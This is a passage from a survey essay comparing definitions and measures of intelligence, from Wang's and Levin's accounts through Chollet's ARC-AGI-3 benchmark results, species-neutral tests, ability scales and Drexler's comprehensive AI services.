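Wang defines intelligence more narrowly, as an information-processing system's capacity to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". *A Discussion to Qualify Intelligence* (2014) dates the first version of this definition to 1995. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains that insufficiency means the system is finite, is open and works in real time. Together with adaptation, these make four requirements, each of which excludes some systems.

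| Requirement | Meaning | Example of what it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | The system has limited storage and processing power | AIXI, which considers every computable environment |
| Open | New information and new kinds of task can arrive at any time | A program that only proves theorems from a fixed set of axioms |
| Real time | The system has to respond while the answer is still useful | A program that may run for as long as it needs |
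| Adaptive | The system uses past experience to predict the future and to divide its resources among competing demands | A sorting program that works the same way every time |

A doctor in a busy emergency department meets all four, so she is intelligent under Wang's definition. She cannot run every test on every patient, so she relies on what she has seen before, decides whom to treat first, and changes her diagnosis when a result surprises her. A machine that knew every medical fact and could instantly compare all possible treatments would save more patients, but it would not be intelligent under this definition, because it would have nothing to learn and no need to put one patient's case before another's.

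AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure and learns from experience, but it is not intelligent at all by Wang's definition because it needs unlimited computing power. The definition also excludes Block's lookup table.

Under Wang's definition, an intelligent machine given ever more memory and speed would solve more and more problems, yet it would stop being intelligent at the imaginary point where its resources became unlimited. This may seem odd, but Wang can answer that a definition only has to decide realistic cases, which is his standard for exactness. No real machine reaches that point, and doubling a computer's memory still leaves it with too little for a world in which anything may come up. For small closed problems, his definition agrees with common judgment. A program that stores the best move for every position in noughts and crosses has all the knowledge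 and resources it needs, so it isn't intelligent under his definition, and hardly anyone would call it intelligent.

Wang's definition has also guided the design of a working program, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). NARS gives each belief a frequency and a confidence. If it has observed nine black ravens and one white one, its belief that ravens are black has a frequency of 9/10 = 0.9 and, with the usual setting, a confidence of 10/(10 + 1), or about 0.91. More observations raise the confidence towards 1, but it never reaches 1, so the system can always revise the belief. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) uses a version of NARS to solve reasoning problems translated from English. The program receives the facts, runs for 20 inference cycles and then receives the question, so its answer depends on what it has derived by then. *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial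 General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* (2021) used another version for a visual reasoning task in real time. Engineers can therefore build on Wang's principle, but both projects are too narrow to show that it is the essence of intelligence.

Wang's definition does not mention a reward or a fixed goal, though the system still has to respond to demands from somewhere. It also requires a single bounded system, so it departs less from the standard picture than Weinbaum and Veitas do. The definition's weaker point is that a system might meet it by constantly learning and reallocating its resources, yet fail at nearly everything it tried. This is a good reason to accept the proposal in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* that success at tasks should count for more. Wang regards intelligence as a matter of degree, but his short definition does not provide a scale. *A Discussion to Qualify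 Intelligence* also identifies quantifying intelligence as the problem.

### Goals without brains

Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, defines intelligence as competence in navigating a space towards desirable regions without getting trapped on the way. A "space" is a set of possible states, such as the physical locations an animal can move through, the shapes a body could take, or the patterns in which its genes could be active. The paper's preprint, *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022), illustrates the trap with a dog that wants something on the other side of a fence. The dog has to go around the fence, which at first takes it further away. A less intelligent animal might stay pressed against the fence.

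In this account, a goal is a state that a system reaches or returns to by different routes when circumstances change. Levin takes this from the psychologist William James, who described intelligence as "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it". Such a goal need not be conscious, and the system does not need a brain.

Levin's best evidence comes from planarians, flatworms that can regrow their heads. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers used a drug to change the pattern of electrical voltages across a worm's body. The worm still looked normal and had one head, but when the researchers cut it, the fragments grew into two-headed worms. These produced more two-headed worms when cut again. The voltage pattern therefore seems to store the body plan that the worm's cells will build after an injury, which can differ from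 its current body. This is stronger evidence of a goal than behaviour alone, because the researchers identified a physical pattern that sets the target and changed the target by altering that pattern.

In another experiment, researchers put planarians in barium chloride, a poison the species is unlikely to have met during its evolution. The heads of about 83% of the worms disintegrated within 72 hours. By day 37 the worms had grown new heads that tolerated the barium. They had changed the activity of about 2,700 genes out of roughly 138,000 catalogued sequences. They lost the tolerance after 30 days in fresh water, so it was not a permanent genetic change.

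Levin also gives up the idea of a single agent. A body contains cells, tissues and organs, each with its own goals, and electrical signals between cells help join them into a larger agent with larger goals. In *The Space Of Possible Minds*, he describes cancer as a breakdown of this arrangement, in which cells lose contact with the group and return to pursuing single-cell goals. He concludes that all intelligences are collective. But each of these agents still has goals, and Levin calls the ability to pursue them the core of being a self. Although he drops the human and the brain as standards, his view of goals is closer to Legg and Hutter's than to Weinbaum and Veitas's.

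Levin's critics think he uses psychological words too freely. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, the philosopher Fred Adams argues that real cognition needs representations, which can be about things and can be wrong, and that cells have "memory" or make "decisions" only in a loose sense. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply with the two-headed worms, since the voltage pattern represents a body that does not yet exist. They also cite a review by Loy and colleagues, which found that some experiments on learning in single-celled organisms do not replicate reliably. The claim that intelligence extends down to single cells depends partly on those experiments, but the planarian results do not.

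### Measuring search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin avoid arguing over words by proposing a number. They treat solving a problem as a search through a space of states and compare the system's search with a blind one:

K = log<sub>10</sub>(τ<sub>blind</sub> / τ<sub>agent</sub>)

Here τ<sub>agent</sub> is the system's cost of reaching the goal, and τ<sub>blind</sub> is the expected cost for a random walk with the same possible moves. K is 0 if the system does no better than chance, 1 if it is ten times as efficient, and 2 if it is a hundred times as efficient. Before calculating K, an observer has to specify the possible states, the moves between them and their costs, which moves are impossible, what counts as success, and how far ahead the system can look.

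Their simpler example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that crawls towards a chemical signal. It has to travel a distance L of 100 micrometres (µm), about ten times its own length. A cell that wandered at random would take a time of roughly L²/D, where D describes how quickly randomly moving cells spread out. Measured values of D are between 30 and 40 µm² per minute.

| | D = 40 | D = 30 |
|---|---|---|
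| Blind search, L²/D | 10,000/40 = 250 minutes, or 15,000 seconds | 10,000/30 ≈ 333 minutes, or 20,000 seconds |
| Actual amoeba | 100 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Ratio | 150 | 200 |
| K | 2.18 | 2.30 |

Some versions of the random-walk formula divide by 2D instead of D. Chis-Ciure and Levin calculate that this would lower K slightly, to between 1.88 and 2.00.

If the bottom counts as its goal, a sinking grain of sand has a K of about 2.3, as high as the amoeba's. A quartz grain 1 µm across sinks through still water at about 0.9 µm per second, so it covers 100 µm in about 110 seconds. With only random jostling from water molecules, it would need around 23,000 seconds, since its diffusion coefficient, D, is about 0.43 µm² per second.

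Chis-Ciure and Levin could reply that they define intelligence as reaching goals despite unforeseen obstacles. A glass plate would stop the grain, while an amoeba might crawl around it. But their amoeba calculation doesn't include an obstacle, so K measures only how quickly something arrives. An observer has to show in some other way that the system has a goal and can reach it by more than one route.

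The planarian calculation does include an obstacle, the barium. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose a worm has to change the right ten of the 2,700 genes, which allows about 5.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, trying every combination would take about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> years. The worms took 37 days, so K is about 21.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that a worm needed to change ten genes. If it needed to change only five of them, the same calculation would give a K of about 8.6. Chis-Ciure and Levin call ten conservative because so many more genes changed, but they do not know how many of those changes were necessary. They also count the time needed to try every combination, although many different combinations might work. If 10<sup>12</sup> of them did, a blind search would usually find one about 10<sup>12</sup>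 times sooner, and K would fall to about 9.

A high K also does not show that the worm explored any alternatives. *Search Without a Searcher* (2026), an essay on evolution, argues that a search without foresight may still be organised. A worm's genes work in networks, so many of them change together, and evolution may have shaped those networks to deal with other poisons. The calculation shows that the worm's response is far from random, but an inherited response that happened to work against barium would have the same K as one found by trial and error.

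### The observer's choice of space

Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K depends on how the observer describes the problem. They give the example of a small brain circuit with 10,000 neurons and a million connections. A blind search could go through possible connection strengths, firing rates, or complete sequences of signals, and each choice gives a different K. They consider it a virtue of K that researchers have to state such choices openly.

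Stating a choice does not make it the right one, however. If two systems face the same problem with the same blind baseline, the baseline cancels out:

K<sub>1</sub> − K<sub>2</sub> = log<sub>10</sub>(τ<sub>2</sub> / τ<sub>1</sub>)

An observer could then rank two amoebas by timing them, without K. The baseline matters only for comparing systems that face different problems, such as an amoeba and a flatworm, and in those comparisons the observer's choices can determine the result. The worm's K of 21 comes from counting combinations of genes and the amoeba's K of 2 from measuring distance, so the difference does not show that the worm is more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's choice of reference machine raised a similar problem, but they at least proposed using the same machine for every agent.

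K is more useful within a single well-understood problem. A biologist could measure how much longer amoebas take after losing a receptor, or how often they still arrive when something blocks the direct path. Those results would also depend on the chosen space, but the space would be the same for every amoeba.

### Does everything become intelligent?

The main objection to these broad definitions is that they include so much that they don't help anyone pick out what they want to study. Levin places simple control systems such as thermostats on his scale because their set point works as a goal. Weinbaum and Veitas go further and attribute limited intelligence to rivers, galaxies, buildings and wars.

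The usual reply is that intelligence comes in degrees. Levin arranges systems by the best way of changing their behaviour. To change what a mechanical clock does, someone has to alter its parts. The owner of a thermostat can change its setting without knowing how it works, a trainer can teach a dog with rewards, and a person may change her mind after hearing a good argument. Levin warns that placing a system too high is also a mistake, since attributing hopes and dreams to a thermostat does not help anyone predict or control it.

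This is a reasonable reply because it makes distinctions that experiments can test. A river belongs with the clock because it has no setting to change and does not respond to training, so engineers who want to redirect it have to move earth or build a dam. Levin accepts that the scale still depends on the observer, because a system may respond to a method nobody has tried. The objection weakens Weinbaum and Veitas's account more, because they have no comparable scale.

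*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) offers another way to distinguish living things from rivers. It argues that a system merely rolling down a physical gradient would fail at a new barrier, whereas organisms find a way past. But a river can also get past a new barrier, since the water behind a dam rises until it spills over the lowest point. The river has only this one response. The planarians changed the activity of thousands of genes and reversed the change when the poison was gone, which is much closer to James's variable means.

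Evolution is a harder case, because it has produced eyes, wings and brains without anyone planning them. Weinbaum and Veitas think it deserves the name "general intelligence" more than anything else. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) more cautiously suggests that one might regard the evolution of life as a remarkable case of problem-solving. Evolution fits open-ended intelligence well, since it produces new kinds of individual along with the problems they face. It partly fits Wang's definition too, because populations are finite, their surroundings keep changing, and their genes preserve what worked in the past, but evolution does not predict anything or decide where to use its resources. James's definition fits worst, because evolution has no fixed target to return to after a disturbance and does not work to bring back a species that has died out.

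Even a narrower definition might not produce a sharp boundary. Facchin argues in *Why can’t we say what cognition is* that cognitive science cannot currently identify a set of conditions shared by all cases of cognition and nothing else. If he is right, scientists who study only animals with brains face the same difficulty, though they have fewer strange cases to explain.

### Colonies, machines and models

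| System | Open-ended intelligence | Wang's definition | Levin's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Very little, since it is a finished product | No, because it does not learn | Very little, since it has a goal but only one way to reach it |
| Ant colony | Yes, as the ants coordinate and form a larger individual | Probably, if the colony counts as one system | Yes, for both the ants and the colony |
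| Chess engine | Very little, because its designers supplied the problem | No, because it is not open to new kinds of task | Some, but only in the space of chess positions |
| Frozen language model | Little in the model, more in the process that produces and uses it | Partly, within the text it is working on | It depends on whether the model has a goal |

These definitions help most with the ant colony, because two of them address whether to treat the ant or the nest as the agent. Weinbaum and Veitas propose finding an agent's boundary by comparing how strongly a group's members affect one another with how strongly the group and its surroundings affect each other. A nest would probably stand out clearly by that test. Levin doesn't need to choose, because he allows agents inside other agents. If a stone falls on the ants' trail, each ant only has to find its way past the stone, but the colony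 may end up with a completely new route to the same food.

A chess engine's K also depends on what the observer counts as an attempt. Suppose a puzzle needs three correct moves, with 30 legal moves each time and only one possible reply from the opponent. Someone playing at random would need about 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 attempts on average, while an engine needs one, so its K is about 4.4. But if the engine examined 27,000 lines of play before it moved, and the observer counts those as attempts too, its K is zero. In Wang's terms, the engine is finite and has to work within the time on its clock, but it is not open.

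A frozen language model comes closer to Wang's conditions. It has limited computing power, and users can give it almost any kind of text. It can adapt to what it reads, but only temporarily, because its parameters are fixed. To apply Levin's account, a tester could give the model a goal, such as repairing a program, and block its first method. If the model found another way to repair the program, it would show variable means, though the goal would have come from the tester. Levin describes current AI systems as flat structures with reliable parts that have little agency, unlike bodies, whose cells pursue goals of their own. He does not claim that these systems have anything like a human mind.

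## Can intelligence be measured without a human scale?

Anyone who wants to measure intelligence has to choose the problems for the test. A test that counted every possible problem equally, to avoid favouring humans, could not tell a good method from a bad one. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s, show that no method of search or prediction does better than any other on average across all possible problems.

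Suppose each day is either dry or wet, and two forecasters who know the weather on Monday and Tuesday have to predict Wednesday's. One always predicts the same weather as Tuesday's, and the other always predicts the opposite. The weather over the three days has eight possible patterns.

| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | "Same as Tuesday" | "Opposite of Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Dry | Dry | Right | Wrong |
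| Dry | Dry | Wet | Wrong | Right |
| Dry | Wet | Dry | Wrong | Right |
| Dry | Wet | Wet | Right | Wrong |
| Wet | Dry | Dry | Right | Wrong |
| Wet | Dry | Wet | Wrong | Right |
| Wet | Wet | Dry | Wrong | Right |
| Wet | Wet | Wet | Right | Wrong |
| **Times right** | | | **4** | **4** |

A cleverer forecaster who also considered Monday would still be right only four times, because each combination of Monday's and Tuesday's weather is followed once by a dry Wednesday and once by a wet one. Excluding some patterns can break the tie. If we exclude the two in which the weather changes every day, "same" is right in four of the remaining six cases and "opposite" in two. If we instead exclude the two in which it never changes, "opposite" is right in four and "same" in two.

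The theorem assumes that all patterns are equally common, which is not true of our world, so it does not show that general intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter avoid the tie by giving more weight to simple environments, but this is a choice about which problems matter, and every other test involves such a choice too.

### Chollet's argument for a human range

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019) argues that intelligence always relates to some range of tasks, and that human intelligence is more specialised than it feels from the inside. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map but bad at finding the longest one, where a simple rule such as always going to the farthest remaining point beats them. Chollet concludes that a human frame of reference is "necessary" for a test of general intelligence, because the human range of tasks is the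 one that people understand and care about.

The theorem supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that a tester needs some range of problems, but these could be the problems a bat faces or those involved in designing computer chips. Chollet's practical reason is better. To compare two systems fairly, a tester has to know what each one knew beforehand, and psychologists have studied what humans know from infancy. He also claims only that his own test measures a "human-like form of general fluid intelligence", where "fluid" means the ability to deal with new problems.

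Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains for the experience and built-in knowledge it uses. In simplified form, his measure for one task is:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts, and experience is the new relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is high if the shortest solution that works for the training examples is little help with the real task. The tester measures a system's intelligence by averaging its results over all the tasks in the chosen range.

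In a made-up example, three programs learn to play a card game equally well. Each has a skill of 1, and the game's generalisation difficulty is 0.6.

| Program | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6/1.0 = 0.6 |
| Program with most of the strategy built in | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6/1.0 = 0.6 |

An ordinary test of skill would rank the three equally. Chollet's measure ranks the quick learner first, and designers gain no advantage by building in knowledge to replace practice.

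*On a measure of intelligence*, a dialogue from 2024, accepts that efficiency at acquiring skills is one sign of intelligence, but one of its speakers doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. That seems right, since an elderly doctor who has stopped learning new methods may still work out what is wrong with a very unusual patient, and most people would call that intelligent.

Like K in Legg and Hutter's formula, Chollet's terms are defined by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a practical substitute. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling every closed shape with red, and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle is new, which limits how much experience helps.

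To control for priors, ARC's puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge: that objects persist and can collide, that shapes can be symmetrical or enclosed, and that some things act with a purpose. People cannot set this knowledge aside for a test, so Chollet allows machines to have it too. ARC therefore measures a human-like form of intelligence, and an extraterrestrial that perceived the world as flows instead of objects might find the puzzles baffling.

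### ARC-AGI-3 and its human baseline

According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most AI systems scored below 20% on the original puzzles until 2024. Newer models score far higher, possibly partly because they were trained on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation that Chollet co-founded, reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) without being given it.

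The Foundation's current test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. A player receives no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and how to win. The Foundation scores each level by comparing the player's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, an AI system that takes 20 scores (10/20)² = 25% on that level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the last counts five times as much as the first. A system that matches people on the first three levels and fails the other two scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40% on the game. A system can't score above 100% on any game.

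Ten members of the public tried each game. At least two of the ten finished each one, which is what the Foundation means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. A typical person would probably fail some of them. To set the baseline for a level, the Foundation ranks the people who completed it by actions and takes the one in the middle, or third place out of four or five. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that at the launch in March 2026 the baseline was the second-best of the ten players. "Human-level" on this test therefore now means the level of a middling successful player, which is a less strict standard than the one used at launch.

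Scores have risen very quickly. In the table below, a "harness" is the software that shows the game to a model and carries out the model's moves.

| Time (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's | 0.50% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Standard | 62.7% |
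| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, while OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material when it became too long. The two GPT-5.6 scores, 7.8% and 38.3%, may not be fully comparable. The second is nearly five times the first, but OpenAI's title, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), refers to a tripling, so the scores may come from different sets of games.

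ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* allows a cleaner comparison because ARC Prize ran both harnesses itself. The Standard harness carried forward only the notes Astra saved, while the Provider Adapter harness preserved Astra's internal reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the Provider Adapter harness, it was above 98% at both settings. Much of the shortfall under the Standard harness therefore seems to come from lost memory rather than an inability to work out the games.

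Which score is fairer depends on the comparison. A common harness without special settings makes it easier to compare models from different companies. For a comparison with people, the higher score is arguably fairer, because the human players could remember their thoughts from earlier moves. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings available to all of a company's customers if the settings and the cost are clearly reported, but he rejects any harness made for the benchmark.

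Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games in few moves, but actions are only one of the resources in Chollet's definition. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the scoring rules don't count internal computation, so a system can reason for any length of time without lowering its score. Astra's run with the Standard harness cost about $26,000 for a set of 55 games, or roughly $475 a game. The Foundation paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or around $18 to $21 per solved game.

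The experience term is also unknown, because outsiders cannot tell how many similar games a model practised on during training. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks these results fit training on similar games, although his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

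The human scale also limits what the test can measure. A game that fewer than two of its ten testers solved went back to its developer, so ARC-AGI-3 contains no games that only a machine can win. Astra's score is also already close to the 100% maximum, so the test can barely distinguish it from a better successor.

### A test for any system

In 2010 the computer scientists José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an intelligence test that did not use any species as its standard. They called it an anytime test because a tester could stop it at any moment and still have an estimate, which would improve the longer the test ran. They meant it to work for animals, people and machines, whether fast or slow, and at any level of ability.

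Hernández-Orallo and Dowe adapted universal intelligence for practical use. Their test begins with very simple environments, then makes them more complex after a success and simpler after a failure, so that no time is wasted on problems far too easy or too hard for the subject. They also excluded environments in which the subject can't recover from one early mistake, and balanced the rewards so that acting at random earns zero on average.

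They changed the definition of complexity too, by counting the time a program takes as well as its length:

complexity = length in bits + log<sub>2</sub>(number of steps)

A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a complexity of 20 + 10 = 30. A 25-bit program that runs for 8 steps has a complexity of 25 + 3 = 28, so it counts as simpler even though it is longer. Unlike K, this quantity is computable in principle, because a computer can abandon any program that has run too long to be the simplest.

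In the 2011 experiment that Legg and Veness discussed, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and others gave a simplified version of the test to 20 people and to Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. The test had seven environments of three to nine cells each. The subject moved from cell to cell, along with two other figures that followed a fixed pattern. One left rewards and the other left penalties, so a subject that recognised them and learned the pattern could collect the rewards and avoid the penalties. People saw abstract symbols on a screen, and nobody explained what the symbols meant.

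The difference between the average scores of the people and Q-learning was not statistically significant. The researchers took this as a sign that the test was missing something, not that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person, and they questioned the test's choice of environments. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues then proposed using environments that contain other agents with some intelligence, since human and animal minds evolved among competitors and partners.

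Chollet's argument predicts this kind of result. With abstract symbols, people could use almost nothing they knew about objects, places and other people, and the environments were small enough for Q-learning to handle with a table. But the researchers' response also shows how hard it is to do without the human reference. They had removed humans from the definition and the scoring, yet they doubted the test because of the human scores. Somebody who fully accepted a non-human definition could have concluded instead that people are not much better than Q-learning at this sort of problem.

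It was still reasonable to doubt the test, because Q-learning fails at many things that people learn easily, and seven tiny environments are a small sample. A tester could reveal those failures by adding larger environments, without assuming that humans must score highest.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) rate the tasks before they rate the systems. Eleven of their 18 scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above.

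In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The solver must say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this puzzle might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

They wrote a rubric for each scale that describes every level and gives three examples of each. The language model GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the authors rated a sample of 900 questions. Three people rated each question, and they discussed their larger disagreements until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. But the five had worked on the project, so outsiders with only the rubrics might agree less.

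A system's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success, provided that the task's other demands are no higher. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if they repeated the hardest questions 500 times, its percentage correct would fall below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3. Unlike an ordinary percentage, the ability score is largely independent of the mixture of easy and hard questions.

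They also used the ratings to predict whether each of 15 language models would answer a particular question correctly. The table scores these predictions by the probability that a question the model got right received a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect predictions would score 1. The table compares these scores with those of a language model that Zhou and colleagues trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions.

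| What the predictor had not seen before | Demand ratings | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Any question from that task | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Any question from that benchmark | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings help most with unfamiliar material, which suggests that they capture something about the tasks themselves. The advantage is small for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, at 0.71 to 0.70 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the drop on new material to a shortage of very hard questions, and models have improved a great deal since then. *Scales++* (2025) uses similar ratings to choose a smaller set of test questions that costs less to run.

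A system's measured ability depends on humans, although Zhou and colleagues stress that it does not depend on how other AI systems perform. The list of abilities comes from research on people, animals and AI, although they left out some standard human categories, such as working memory, because these reveal little about machines. The scale for length uses the time a competent human would need. Most importantly, the levels reflect how few people can answer correctly. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10<sup>l−1</sup> can answer a question at level l, so about one in a hundred can answer at level 3 and one in ten thousand at level 5.

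A human reference point need not be a serious fault. Fahrenheit's scale has one too, and people can still use it for the temperature of a furnace because physicists have laws that extend it far beyond anything a body can survive. Rarity among people provides no such extension. At level 10, only about eight people alive could answer the question. At level 12 there would probably be nobody, and the rule could not be used to tell whether one impossible question was harder than another. Zhou and colleagues plan to add levels above 5 with a second rubric, which would need some other basis for levels beyond what any person can do.

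### Lessons from testing animals

Psychologists who study animals have long dealt with tests that suit one species better than another. Gibbons once seemed poor at pulling strings to get food, but the strings lay flat on a surface, and gibbons have long, hooked hands that suit branches but make it hard to pick up flat objects. When Benjamin Beck raised the strings in 1967, the gibbons did well. Elephants seemed unable to use a stick to reach fruit, but an elephant smells with its trunk, and holding a stick interferes with that. When researchers gave an elephant named Kandula a large cube, he rolled it under the fruit and stood on it.

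In both cases, the researchers changed how the animal perceived the problem or acted on it, but left the reasoning much the same. As Rees points out, decades of such work show that people can design experiments to study minds unlike their own. They don't have to give every species the same task in the same form.

The same issue arises with ARC-AGI-3. A person sees a coloured picture, while a language model may receive 4,096 numbers, one for each cell. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines results on the test. *ARC-AGI-3* denies that perception is the limiting factor, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a hand-built harness, up from zero without it. On another game, however, it scored zero both with and without the harness. The 97.1% score shows that the format does not make success impossible, but a test that a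 model can pass with enough help might still be a poor measure of its intelligence. Testers could learn more by giving a model the same games as numbers, pictures and verbal descriptions.

In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She calls AI an "alien intelligence" and proposes adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, who cannot explain their reasoning either. Her cautionary examples include a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s.

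Clever Hans was a horse that tapped out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans did well only when he could see somebody who knew the answer. That person unknowingly tensed up while Hans was tapping and relaxed slightly at the right number, and Hans would then stop. Pfungst discovered this by using questioners who did not know the answer or whom Hans could not see. More correct answers under the original conditions would not have revealed it. A language model might also succeed by using a clue that the tester overlooked, such as a puzzle format that appeared in its training data.

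Mitchell and Martha Lewis used this method in 2024 on letter puzzles. If *abcd* changes to *abce*, then *ijkl* should change to *ijkm*. They gave people and several GPT models the same kind of puzzle with a shuffled alphabet and told them its order. People still did well, but the models' scores fell sharply. Those models are now old, but the method can be used on newer ones. It measures how much a system's performance changes when an irrelevant detail changes, so it mainly compares the system with itself.

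The human participants were still useful. The models' scores might have fallen only because the shuffled puzzles were harder, and people's results made that less likely. But a shuffled alphabet may cause a language model difficulties that it doesn't cause a person. A tester could check for this without people by asking the model separately which letter follows another in the new order. If the model answers correctly but still fails the puzzles, the unfamiliar alphabet alone doesn't explain the failure.

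## Can intelligence belong to a set of services instead of an agent?

An intelligence test needs a subject to take it, such as a horse, a child or a language model. It is less clear who would take the test if the problem were keeping a hospital supplied with blood. Forecasting programs, drivers, refrigerators and clerks all contribute, but none does the whole job. Robert Cummins's sense of "functional" suits such cases because it describes each part by its causal contribution to a larger system, whether or not the part has a mind.

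In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that a set of AI services could do everything people want from a superintelligent agent without being one.

### Comprehensive AI services

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client. The client may be a person who wants a letter in French, or another program that needs a weather forecast. He calls his model comprehensive AI services (CAIS), where "comprehensive" means what "general" means in AGI. No single service has to be general, because the set includes the service of developing new services. Suppose a shipping company needs a program to plan how to load a new type of vessel. Some services could find out what the company wants, others could design and train the program, and others could look for faults in it and improve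 it after the first voyages.

Drexler thinks people overlook this possibility because they picture intelligence as a mind. Even researchers who model AI as an abstract rational agent, with no human feelings or values, give it the role a mind has in a person, guiding one individual's decisions. Nick Bostrom wrote that human minds form a tiny cluster in the space of possible minds, and Drexler adds that minds form a tiny cluster in the space of possible intelligent systems.

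An evaluator could still treat the whole set of services as one agent, since Legg and Hutter's formula applies to any rule that turns a history into an action. Drexler replies that such a description can be nearly uninformative. Even a system that never does anything meets the standard conditions for rational choice, because it never makes two choices that conflict. He denies only that the set must pursue a goal of its own. Two suppliers competing for a contract, for example, each want to win but have no goal as a pair.

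Attributing intelligence to a set of services removes humans as the measure of ability, but the account still involves them because services have clients, and a chain of programs serving other programs normally ends with a person. Drexler accepts that an autonomous system might serve nobody, and he thinks it would then be better described in terms of goals.

### Learning and performing

In the essay *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, Drexler separates two properties that are both called "intelligence". People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, even if she cannot do much yet. They call an expert intelligent because of what he can do, and would still call him intelligent if an injury stopped him from forming new memories.

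Healthy people learn as they work, but AI developers routinely separate the two. A company can release a fixed version of a program, collect experience from thousands of copies, train a new version centrally and send it to all of them. If one delivery robot gets stuck on an unusual kerb, every robot in the fleet may handle that kerb better after the next update, although none learned anything while working. Drexler adds that even a system trained with rewards no longer needs them once training is over.

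A frozen language model is therefore intelligent in one of these senses. It is only partly intelligent under Wang's definition, because its learning is temporary, and Chollet's measure covers only learning. Drexler's essay *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026) objects to definitions that require both abilities, because they exclude human infants as well as frozen models.

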